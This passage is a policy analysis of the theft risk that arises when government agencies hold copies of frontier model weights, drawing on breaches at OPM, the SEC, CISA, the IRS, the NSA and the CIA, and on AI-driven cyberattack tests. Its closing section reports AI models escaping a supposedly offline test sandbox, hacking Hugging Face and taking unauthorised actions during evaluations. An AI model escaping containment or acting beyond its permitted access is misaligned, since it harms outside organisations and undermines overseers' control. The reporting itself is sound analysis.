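| Agency copy as exposed as the developer's | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Well-guarded copy, truly deleted after 30 days | 10% | 0.17% | 10.1% |
| Well-guarded copy kept all year, with better security at the developer | 8.2% | 2% | 10% |

In the second row, the total risk of theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98) = 0.118, so the agency's copy adds 1.8 percentage points to the developer's 10%. If the agency protects its copy only as well as the developer does, that copy adds 9 points and nearly doubles the risk.

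The added risk depends heavily on how long the agency keeps the copy. Thirty days is about a twelfth of a year, so a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft falls to about 0.17 per cent, and the copy adds only 0.15 percentage points of risk. On these assumptions, a law that limited agencies to 30 days and ensured deletion would remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk for each model. But if an agency tested twelve models in turn, for a month each, its chance of losing at least one during the year would again be about 2 per cent.

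The last row gives the break-even point. Government oversight might lead a developer to fix weaknesses in its own security, and that could make up for the risk from the agency's copy. If *p* is the developer's original risk and *q* the agency's, the two effects cancel when the developer's risk falls to

(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If the developer's risk is 10 per cent and the agency's is 2 per cent, oversight would have to cut the developer's risk to about 8.2 per cent to offset the agency's. That is a reduction of a little under a fifth, which is plausible for a company with ordinary weaknesses. For the 30-day copy, a fall to about 9.85 per cent would be enough. But if the agency's risk is also 10 per cent, the developer's would have to fall to zero, which oversight could not achieve.

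The security improvement counts in favour of weight transfer only if the developer would not have made it without the transfer. An official can find weaknesses in a developer's security by reading documents, interviewing staff or inspecting the site, none of which requires the agency to hold the weights. If the developer makes the same improvement without a second copy being created, its risk falls to 8.2 per cent and the agency adds no risk of its own.

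### Several models in one place

When a single agency holds several developers' weights in one facility, a break-in is less likely than if the weights were spread across separate facilities, but the thief can take every model. Suppose five developers' models go to five separate government facilities, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a break-in. The chance that at least one facility loses its model in a given year is about 9.6 per cent, and the chance that all five do is around three in a billion. If one facility with the same 2 per cent chance holds all five models, the yearly chance of losing all five is 2 per cent.

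In both cases, the agencies would lose one model every ten years on average. In the first case they would lose models one at a time, and in the second they would lose all five together about once every fifty years.

Whether pooling copies of all five companies' models in a single facility is worse than keeping them apart depends on what the thief wants. The leading models are close in ability, so a criminal group that steals one gains little from the other four. Against such a group, a single facility is arguably better because it makes it less likely that anything is stolen. A rival state might gain more from the full set. It could compare how the five companies built their models, and no American developer would still have a leading model that the rival state lacked. Governments usually worry about a rare disaster more than its expected harm would suggest, which is a reason not to pool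 the copies.

Pooling also affects the 2 per cent chance of a break-in. A facility with five models is worth more effort to a spy than a facility with one, and if the extra effort raised the chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss would double. But an agency could spend its whole security budget on one site instead of spreading it over five. S. 2938 would put the programme in one department, so this trade-off would arise once several developers had sent their weights.

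### Testing the assumptions

#### Independence

Assuming that the two thefts are independent has little effect on the result. If the chance of theft is 10 per cent from the developer and 2 per cent from the agency, the chance that at least one copy is stolen must be between 10 and 12 per cent. It is 10 per cent if every thief who could take the agency's copy would have taken the developer's anyway, and 12 per cent if the two thefts never coincide. Independence gives 11.8 per cent, near the top of that range, so assuming it slightly favours the critics of government access.

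Those limits hold only if the agency's copy leaves the developer's own risk unchanged, and it may not. An intruder in the agency's network could find passwords for the developer's systems, or documents describing their defences, and use them to attack the developer's copy. Government access would then raise both numbers. The remedy is to keep the agency's systems separate from the developer's and to give officials no more information than they need.

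#### Equal attractiveness to spies

The simple model also does not account for spies choosing their targets, because it assigns each copy a fixed risk of theft. Suppose one team has the resources for a single serious attempt, and a 10 per cent chance of success against the developer. If its chance against the agency is 2 per cent, it will attack the developer, and the agency's copy will not change the risk of theft. If its chance against the agency is 15 per cent, it will attack the agency instead, and the risk will rise from 10 to 15 per cent. The simple model, which treats the two risks as independent, would give 23.5 per cent.

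A leading state can attack both the company and the agency, and it may already have people trying to penetrate the agency for reasons unrelated to AI. Stealing the weights would then require very little extra effort. This is the best reason to think that the chance of theft from the agency could exceed 2 per cent even with competent security, and agencies have lost valuable secrets before. Criminals may prefer to attack the company, since a company is easier to extort than a government.

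#### Real deletion

The benefit of a 30-day limit depends on thieves arriving at a steady rate. An intruder who is already inside the agency's network when the weights arrive could use a fast connection to copy a file the size of Kimi K3 in an afternoon. Suppose that half of the agency's 2 per cent risk comes from intruders already in place and half from those who would arrive over the year. A 30-day copy then faces a risk of about 1.1 per cent, more than six times the figure in the table. A short limit therefore works best when the weights are kept on a clean machine built for the purpose, with no connection to the agency's everyday network.

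If deletion fails, the risk of theft continues every year. A forgotten backup with a 2 per cent yearly chance of theft has almost a 6 per cent chance of being stolen within three years. A late theft would probably do less damage, because old models lose their lead quickly. In 2026 AISI compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A thief who waited two years might therefore get a model no better than those available for free. AISI cautioned that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability. An unreleased model is worth most in its first months, when pre-release testers would have it.

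### Cheaper attacks

All these chances depend on the resources an attack requires, and AI is reducing what attackers need. The clearest evidence is a test that UK AISI published on 1 December 2026. AISI tests whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish on "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

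The December test used a much harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design.

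| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

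The test left out several things that protect a real network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) noted that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation that included attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the top level, "Elite".

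Even with those limits, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run needed less time and money than RAND allows its weakest attacker, the amateur whom SL1 should stop. That attacker has several days and up to $1,000. The run took less than a day and about a sixth of that money to compromise a network that followed many of the recommended practices. RAND defined its levels in 2024 by the attacker's resources, so as AI lets attackers do more with the same money, an organisation has to keep improving its defences to stay at the same level. An agency or developer that reached SL3 two years ago may no longer meet it.

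Attacks outside the laboratory have also begun to change, though less dramatically. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of model access. It also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. The main victims for now are therefore organisations that neglect basic security. If open models continue to follow closed ones by less than a year, attackers could have a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, before the end of 2027.

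Developers and agencies that hold weights all face this problem. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculus "for all organisations". In the illustrative model, suppose that attacks become easier and both chances of theft double, to 20 per cent for the developer and 4 per cent for the agency. The total rises to 23.2 per cent. Most of the increase comes from the developer's own copy, but the agency's copy also adds more risk than before, 3.2 points instead of 1.8.

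The developer and the agency may not be affected equally, however. An AI system attacking over a network cannot reach a properly air-gapped machine without help from someone inside. If the agency's chance of theft stayed at 2 per cent while the developer's doubled, the agency's copy would add only 1.6 percentage points, slightly less than before. If the agency kept the weights on an ordinary office network and was slow to fix software flaws, its chance might climb to 10 per cent, and its copy would add 8 points.

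A successful theft could also make the next one easier. Whoever stole the weights of a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could remove its safeguards and use it to attack other developers and agencies, and OpenAI could not stop them by closing an account. A poorly protected copy at one agency could therefore endanger the models of developers that had never sent that agency anything. The simple model leaves out this risk because it counts each theft as a separate loss.

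## What does the government's record of protecting secrets show?

A second copy of the weights adds about 2 or 9 percentage points to the risk of theft, depending on how well the agency guards it. Nobody has measured how well agencies guard weights, because hardly any have held a frontier model. The nearest evidence is their record of protecting other valuable data. The best-documented failure is the theft of security-clearance files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources department.

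### The theft from OPM

People who apply for an American security clearance must disclose their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and past drug use. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept the files from applicants' background investigations. A foreign intelligence service could use these files to find people to recruit or blackmail. The thieves who stole them were probably based in China, according to SecurityWeek.

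The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known intrusion into the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) network to July 2012. OPM learned of a breach only in March 2014, after an outside party noticed it. Staff then watched the intruder for about two months before acting. In the meantime, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background investigations. A witness told the committee that some of the documents may have contained account names, machine names and network addresses, which would help anyone planning a second theft.

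On 7 May 2014, a second intruder logged in to the network of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) with a background-check contractor's credentials. OPM expelled the first intruder on 27 May, unaware that the second was already inside.

FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015), which draws on an official timeline, gives the dates of the main thefts. The second intruder began copying background investigations on 3 July 2014 and continued until August. In October the intruder moved to an Interior Department data centre that stored OPM's personnel records, and took those on 15 December. The intruder then took fingerprints around 26 March 2015. OPM found out in April, after a contractor on its security team noticed traffic to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under Captain America's real name, Steve Rogers. By the time OPM alerted the government's computer emergency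 team on 15 April, the intruder had been inside for 343 days.

OPM's account of the damage kept getting worse. In July 2014, the same month the second intruder began copying clearance files, OPM said the first had taken no personal information. In June 2015 it announced the loss of personnel records on 4.2 million people, and in July the loss of background investigations on more than 20 million. That September, *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* (Schumach, 2015) put the second figure at 21.5 million. Because some people appeared in both sets of files, the total was 22.1 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The September statement also raised the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. Like stolen weights, stolen fingerprints cannot be cancelled and reissued.

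OPM had years of warning. Michael Esser of the inspector general's office told the House Oversight Committee in June 2015 that every security audit from 2007 to 2013 had raised serious concerns about how the agency managed its systems. The employees responsible for security often had no technical background and did the work on top of another job. OPM had no complete list of its servers, so it could not know whether it had checked them all. Eleven of the 21 systems due for a new security authorisation in 2014 did not get one by the end of the year.

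In November 2014, the inspector general advised OPM to consider shutting down the systems that lacked authorisation. Katherine Archuleta, the director, kept them running because the agency's other work depended on them. She told the hearing, correctly, that the intruders were already inside when the advice came. They had also taken the clearance files by then, but they took the personnel records a month later and the fingerprints four months later. A shutdown might have saved some of this data, although the personnel records were at the Interior Department and might have stayed online anyway.

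The House Oversight Committee's staff report *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that OPM could have prevented the breach and had misled the public about its extent. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned in July 2015. A federal appeals court later let employees sue under the Privacy Act, ruling that OPM's failure would be wilful if, as they alleged, it had chosen to carry on despite the warnings, Courthouse News reported. The Act protects records about individuals, so an AI developer could not use it to sue over stolen weights.

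The audits that OPM failed to act on probably matter most for model weights. S. 2938 sets no security standard of its own, so the existing information security law would have to protect weights held under the bill. The auditors were applying that law's predecessor, which ensured that they recorded OPM's faults every year but did not get OPM to fix them.

The dates are also relevant to the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409. The second intruder started copying the clearance files 57 days after logging in, so a file that OPM had deleted after 30 days would have been gone by then. But a deadline helps less against intruders who are already inside, and OPM had intruders on its network, on and off, for nearly three years.

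### Data that companies and taxpayers had to hand over

The court in the OPM case noted that people had given the government their information "voluntarily", since nobody has to apply for a government job. A developer under S. 2938 would have less choice. It would be more like a listed company that has to publish its results, or a telephone carrier that the law requires to have a wiretap system. Hackers have also entered some of those wiretap systems.

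#### The SEC's filing system

American listed companies must file their results with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through its EDGAR system. A company can first send a test filing to check that the system will accept the real one. Companies should have used dummy figures in these tests, according to an unnamed source in Fortune (2017), but some sent their actual results.

Between May and October 2016, hackers copied thousands of test filings from EDGAR, the SEC's filing system, to a server in Lithuania. Traders then bought and sold shares before the news in them became public. The SEC said the hackers had exploited a software flaw in the part of EDGAR that handled test filings (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). The Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* adds that they used phishing, malware and directory traversal, which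 makes a server return files from folders that should be closed to outsiders.

According to the indictment, one company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 p.m. on 19 May 2016, and the thieves had a copy six minutes later. By 3.59 a conspirator had bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company published its results at 4.02, and the conspirator made more than $270,000 by selling over the next day. Limiting how long the SEC kept the filing would not have helped, because the thieves copied it so soon after it arrived.

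As with OPM, the first account of the loss was far too low. Fortune's source thought that only "a couple" of companies had sent real data, but SEC (2019) later alleged that traders had used stolen information ahead of at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million.

The SEC fixed the flaw promptly after finding it, but word of the intrusion spread slowly, even inside the commission. Clayton (2019) recalled in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action* that he learned of the 2016 intrusion only in August 2017, shortly after becoming chairman. The public found out that September. A developer whose weights leaked from the Energy Department might wait longer to find out, because S. 2938 would not require the department to notify the developer.

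The alleged hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, had already been charged over the theft of unpublished press releases from three private newswires. According to the SEC, he turned to EDGAR after the newswires. The case illustrates the second-copy argument, since the same kind of information was held in several places, and when one source was used up or closed, there was another to attack. It gives less support to the idea that government is the weak link, because the private newswires were breached first.

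#### CISA's chemical-security tool

For years, federal law required plants with large stocks of certain dangerous chemicals to report through CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The plants submitted details of their chemicals, their security plans and analyses of their own weak points. They also sent the names of staff and visitors to be checked against a terrorist watch list. Much of this information would have been useful to an attacker, as accounts of AI developers' cybersecurity would be.

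In January 2024, an intruder got into a CISA system through a remote-access device made by Ivanti and installed a web shell, a program for sending commands to a machine over the web. CISA detected the activity on 26 January, three days after the intrusion began, and took the system offline (CISA, 2024). Its investigators found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti device or removed any data. CISA had encrypted everything in the system and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

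This is the most encouraging of these cases. CISA noticed the intruder in days, whereas OPM took most of a year, and the encryption seems to have worked. Encryption would offer less protection to a model under test, because the computer running the model needs the key.

Even so, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*, CISA classed the intrusion as a "major incident" under federal law because of the number of people and organisations potentially affected, and had been warning others since 2020 about state-backed hackers exploiting Ivanti products. If the agency that gives this advice can be breached through an Ivanti flaw, a new testing office could be too. CISA also helped design the early-access framework under Executive Order 14409.

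The most relevant detail for weights is that CISA kept the data after the chemical-security programme ended. CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft* notes that the programme expired in July 2023. Six months later, submissions from as far back as 2007 were still exposed to an intruder. Weights held under S. 2938 could likewise be kept after their programme ends.

CISA wrote to the plants on 20 June 2024, nearly five months after the intrusion. It had never collected addresses for the people whose names the plants had submitted, so it asked the plants to write to them.

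#### The tax returns

Insiders can do as much damage as hackers. Between 2018 and 2020, Charles Littlejohn, an employee of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton working at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), stole the tax returns of Donald Trump and of thousands of the wealthiest Americans and gave them to news organisations. Prosecutors said he had applied for the work specifically to get Trump's returns, according to CBS News. Background checks would have been unlikely to reveal this, since they mostly cover applicants' past conduct.

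According to the Department of Justice's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, Littlejohn ran broad searches to hide whose tax returns he wanted. He avoided IRS controls meant to detect and stop large transfers by uploading the files to a private website, then saved them to personal devices, including an iPod. The limits on transfer speed that RAND recommends for weights could fail in the same way if they didn't cover every route out of the system.

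Littlejohn was sentenced to five years in prison and lost an appeal against the sentence in July 2026 (Tillman, 2026, *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*). The Treasury Department said the leak affected about 406,000 taxpayers and announced that it was canceling 31 contracts with Booz Allen worth $4.8 million a year (*Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton*). Booz Allen told FedScoop that its help had led to Littlejohn's prosecution. In April 2026, a federal judge let a proposed class action proceed against the firm and the IRS (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Booz Allen, IRS Can’t Escape Class Suit Over Littlejohn Leaks*).

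These penalties may deter the next contractor, but they did not recover the returns. They also fell mostly on the thief and his employer, so an official deciding how carefully to guard a company's weights would have more reason to worry about missing a testing deadline than about a theft that might never be discovered.

### Losses at the NSA and the CIA

The National Security Agency and the CIA depend on keeping secrets more than OPM, the SEC and the IRS do, yet both have lost collections of hacking tools. These tools resemble model weights more closely than personnel records do, because whoever copies them can use them.

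In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools from the NSA. In April 2017, it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. In May, North Korean hackers used EternalBlue in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. In June, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage to companies around the world. No public account has established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools.

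Most of the harm therefore fell on people who had nothing to do with the NSA, and the same could happen after the theft of a model that is good at cyberattacks. An important difference is that thieves could keep using a stolen model to look for new flaws after their victims had fixed the old ones. EternalBlue did not work on computers that had Microsoft's fix for the Windows flaw, which was issued a month before the group published the tool, although NotPetya could still reach those computers with passwords stolen from infected ones.

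In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who had helped build such tools, had stolen them. A jury convicted him in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years for the theft and other crimes. Prosecutors showed that he had copied backup files from a network with no connection to the internet.

The CIA's review of the theft, which Senator Ron Wyden published in part in 2020, estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is more than twenty times the size of Kimi K3. The reviewers found that users had shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable drives. They also said that if Schulte had given the data to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

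The Vault 7 leak is the strongest evidence against relying on an air gap alone. The network kept outsiders away, but the people inside it could copy almost anything, including old backups. An agency that kept weights on an isolated machine would also need to restrict access to its drives and backups.

### Breaches at the Energy and Commerce Departments

S. 2938 would send weights to the Energy Department, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers entered the office systems of both departments through a corrupted update to SolarWinds, a program for managing networks.

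In July 2025, attackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. The victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons and oversees Los Alamos. The department said the attack affected only a very small number of its systems, partly because it used Microsoft's cloud service. The flaw existed only in versions of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers. News reports at the time mentioned no known loss of classified information.

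In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. Perfect security on the department's own computers would not have stopped them, because the key belonged to Microsoft. An agency that tests models on rented cloud computers is exposed to the cloud company's security weaknesses as well as its own.

All of these attacks reached office systems, where model weights should never be stored. They matter to weight theft mainly because people are tempted to put files where it is convenient to work on them, and because a spy can learn from office emails and documents where the weights are and who looks after them.

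### The copy at Los Alamos

According to cobazpost, the weights of OpenAI's o3 were already at Los Alamos when the SharePoint attack reached NNSA. About six weeks later, NNSA (2025) announced that Venado, the laboratory's air-gapped supercomputer, was running OpenAI's models.

Nobody has publicly reported a compromise of that copy, as one would expect if the isolation worked. The attackers came in through servers on the internet that had no connection to Venado. This is limited but useful evidence that a breach of an agency's office network need not expose weights the agency holds elsewhere.

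However, one copy without a reported theft does not show that the risk is low. By early December 2026, the o3 weights had been at Los Alamos for about a year and a half. Even if the chance of theft were 50 per cent a year, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no theft in that time (0.5 to the power of 1.5 is 0.35). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 2 per cent, agencies would have to keep copies for about 148 copy-years without a theft, for example 15 copies for ten years each.

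The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a theft and make it public. The CIA's reviewers doubted that anyone would notice, and a classified laboratory might have good reasons not to disclose a theft. And o3 is now an old model, so a year without the theft of an unreleased frontier model would be better evidence.

### From past breaches to model weights

The list of breaches can't be turned into a reliable rate, because there is no reliable count of comparable systems. OPM, EDGAR, the chemical-security tool and the IRS are in this account because something went wrong there, and the government does not announce each year that a database has remained secure. Suppose, as a guess, that agencies had run 20 systems as attractive to attackers as these four over ten years. Four intrusions in 200 system-years would be a rate of 2 per cent a year. If there were 2,000 such systems, which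 is also a guess, the rate would be 0.02 per cent.

The number of breaches is uncertain too. Andy Ozment, a Homeland Security official, told the OPM hearing that as agencies' detection improved, they would find more incidents, including some already under way. A department that reports several intrusions may therefore be safer than one that reports none.

The breaches also don't show that agencies protect data worse than companies do. At the same hearing, Representative Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, listed recent thefts from the insurer Anthem (80 million people), JPMorgan (76 million) and Target (70 million). AI companies have had breaches too. But under S. 2938, the Energy Department would hold a copy of a model in addition to the developer's, which would add some risk even if the department protected data better than the developer.

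A weights file's size protects it less when a thief has more time to copy it. For some of these cases, the table gives the connection speed a thief would need to copy a file the size of Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) in the time available.

| Time available | Where it comes from | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | Theft of the EDGAR test filing | 35 gigabits per second |
| 3 days | Intrusion into CISA's chemical-security tool | 48 megabits per second |
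| 30 days | Early access under Executive Order 14409 | 4.8 megabits per second |
| 286 days | First theft of OPM clearance files to detection | 0.5 megabits per second |

Stealing model weights as quickly as the data was taken from EDGAR would be almost impossible, and a security team would probably notice the attempt. Over 30 days, an intruder could copy them at a lower speed than many home internet connections provide. Over the 286 days that passed at OPM, the transfer could be slow enough to blend in with ordinary office traffic. The size of the weights therefore helps protect them at an agency that watches its network closely, but does little at one like OPM. A thief could also avoid the network by using a portable drive, as happened at the CIA.

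An agency can isolate model weights in a way that OPM could not isolate its personnel files. Offices across the government had to consult and update those files every day, which is why Archuleta was reluctant to turn systems off. Few people need to handle a file of weights, even at the national laboratories, where OpenAI puts the number of scientists at about 15,000. A testing agency could therefore keep the weights on a separate machine and switch it off between tests.

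## How safe are the weights if they stay with the developer?

Even if an agency carefully isolates its copy, the developer still has the original on machines that serve customers. The chance that someone steals that original is the baseline for judging any risk that government access adds. The leading American developers can probably keep out most criminals but not the best state hackers, though no published audit confirms this.

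### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone develop biological weapons. The company described more than 100 controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. One required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. RAND's experts disagreed about this kind of cap, but a large developer's decision to use one suggests that it is at least practical.

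Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale to set targets. It recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The framework did not claim that Google had reached these targets. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun keeping some of its technology on offline computers and blocking internet connections that staff had not specifically approved.

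Such statements are hard to compare. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how to make developers improve their security, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together drew on six sets of standards. The companies also differed on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could stop these attackers. A company has little reason to invent a weakness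 in its own defences, so this admission is better evidence than a list of controls. Anthropic's claim about other developers deserves less weight, because it cannot see inside their networks and benefits if everyone looks equally exposed.

### Outside ratings

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* describes both companies as below SL3. Without a published score, outsiders can't tell whether the companies reached SL3. Either way, both would be at least one level short of SL4, the first level meant to stop leading state agencies.

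Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described. As Faisal recounts, it said RAND did them without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outside assessor may give a company too little credit for defences it keeps secret, or miss weaknesses only an insider would know about. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and OpenAI did not immediately comment.

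Still, the rating fits the other evidence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. The speaker in FAR.AI's talk had guessed that most developers were moving from SL2 to SL3, and Anthropic's report ruled out much the same attackers that SL3 does. These sources aren't fully independent, because people in this small field read the same RAND report and talk to one another. But nobody, including the companies, has publicly claimed that either can reliably stop a leading state.

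The harshest assessment came in April 2025 from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has worked for the US government. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports Gladstone's warning that attackers could steal models from the best AI data centres or disable the sites for months with fairly cheap attacks. Edouard Harris, a co-author, feared that companies would be unable to refit dozens of sites to the necessary level of security. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, a commentary based partly on that report, adds that some of the sabotage would cost less than $20,000, and that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to important secrets, including weights. Gladstone had unusual access to people in the industry, but the claim about Chinese access is a judgement about what spies could do, not a report of a particular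 theft.

An official audit could replace some of this guesswork. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would direct the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine the security measures protecting model weights. The auditors would need to see how a company stores its weights but would not need a copy.

### Thefts and intrusions at AI companies

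The best-known criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with technology companies in China, he had pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. They did not contain a model's weights, and his method would have been impractical for a file of several terabytes. It worked well for documents, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider training methods harder to guard than weights.

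In 2023, an intruder entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company designed its AI. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the breach as a reason for government help. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the intruder was a private individual and had taken no customer data. Two government agencies, OPM and the SEC, were also slow to disclose breaches.

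*Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with Claude's help and reached its private code. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, so this was a test rather than a theft. Inviting outsiders to attack is a sign of good practice, since the company can fix what they find. But a hostile group could presumably have used the same weakness, and private code can show an intruder how a company trains its models and where it keeps them.

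#### The unauthorised users of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg reported that members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using it the same day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, explains that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, and guessed where the model was online.

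The group showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

Nobody has reported that the group took the weights, although some headlines used the word "leaked". The group used a privileged version, and Anthropic could end that use by closing the access route. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it was still using the model two weeks after the announcement.

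The case matters for government access because of how the group got in. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. A few dozen government testers would add little to that number, but they would matter much more if they were the only outsiders with access to an unreleased model.

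### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. The closest cases are the leaks of Meta's model in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024, which came from copies the companies had given to other people.

That record is only partly reassuring, because a state that stole a model for its own hackers would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) about a security official at one AI company who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's had appeared in China. The story is second-hand, and the official's reasoning is poor. A spy agency would not make a stolen model public, and a similar Chinese model would not prove theft, since a rival could produce one by distillation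 or its own research.

Developers seem to take the threat seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who argues that states now target large technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI had been testing the models internally in a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face through a previously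 unknown flaw, and that OpenAI's staff did not know for several days.

Anthropic then found three cases in which its own models had hacked outside organisations (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported further incidents in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

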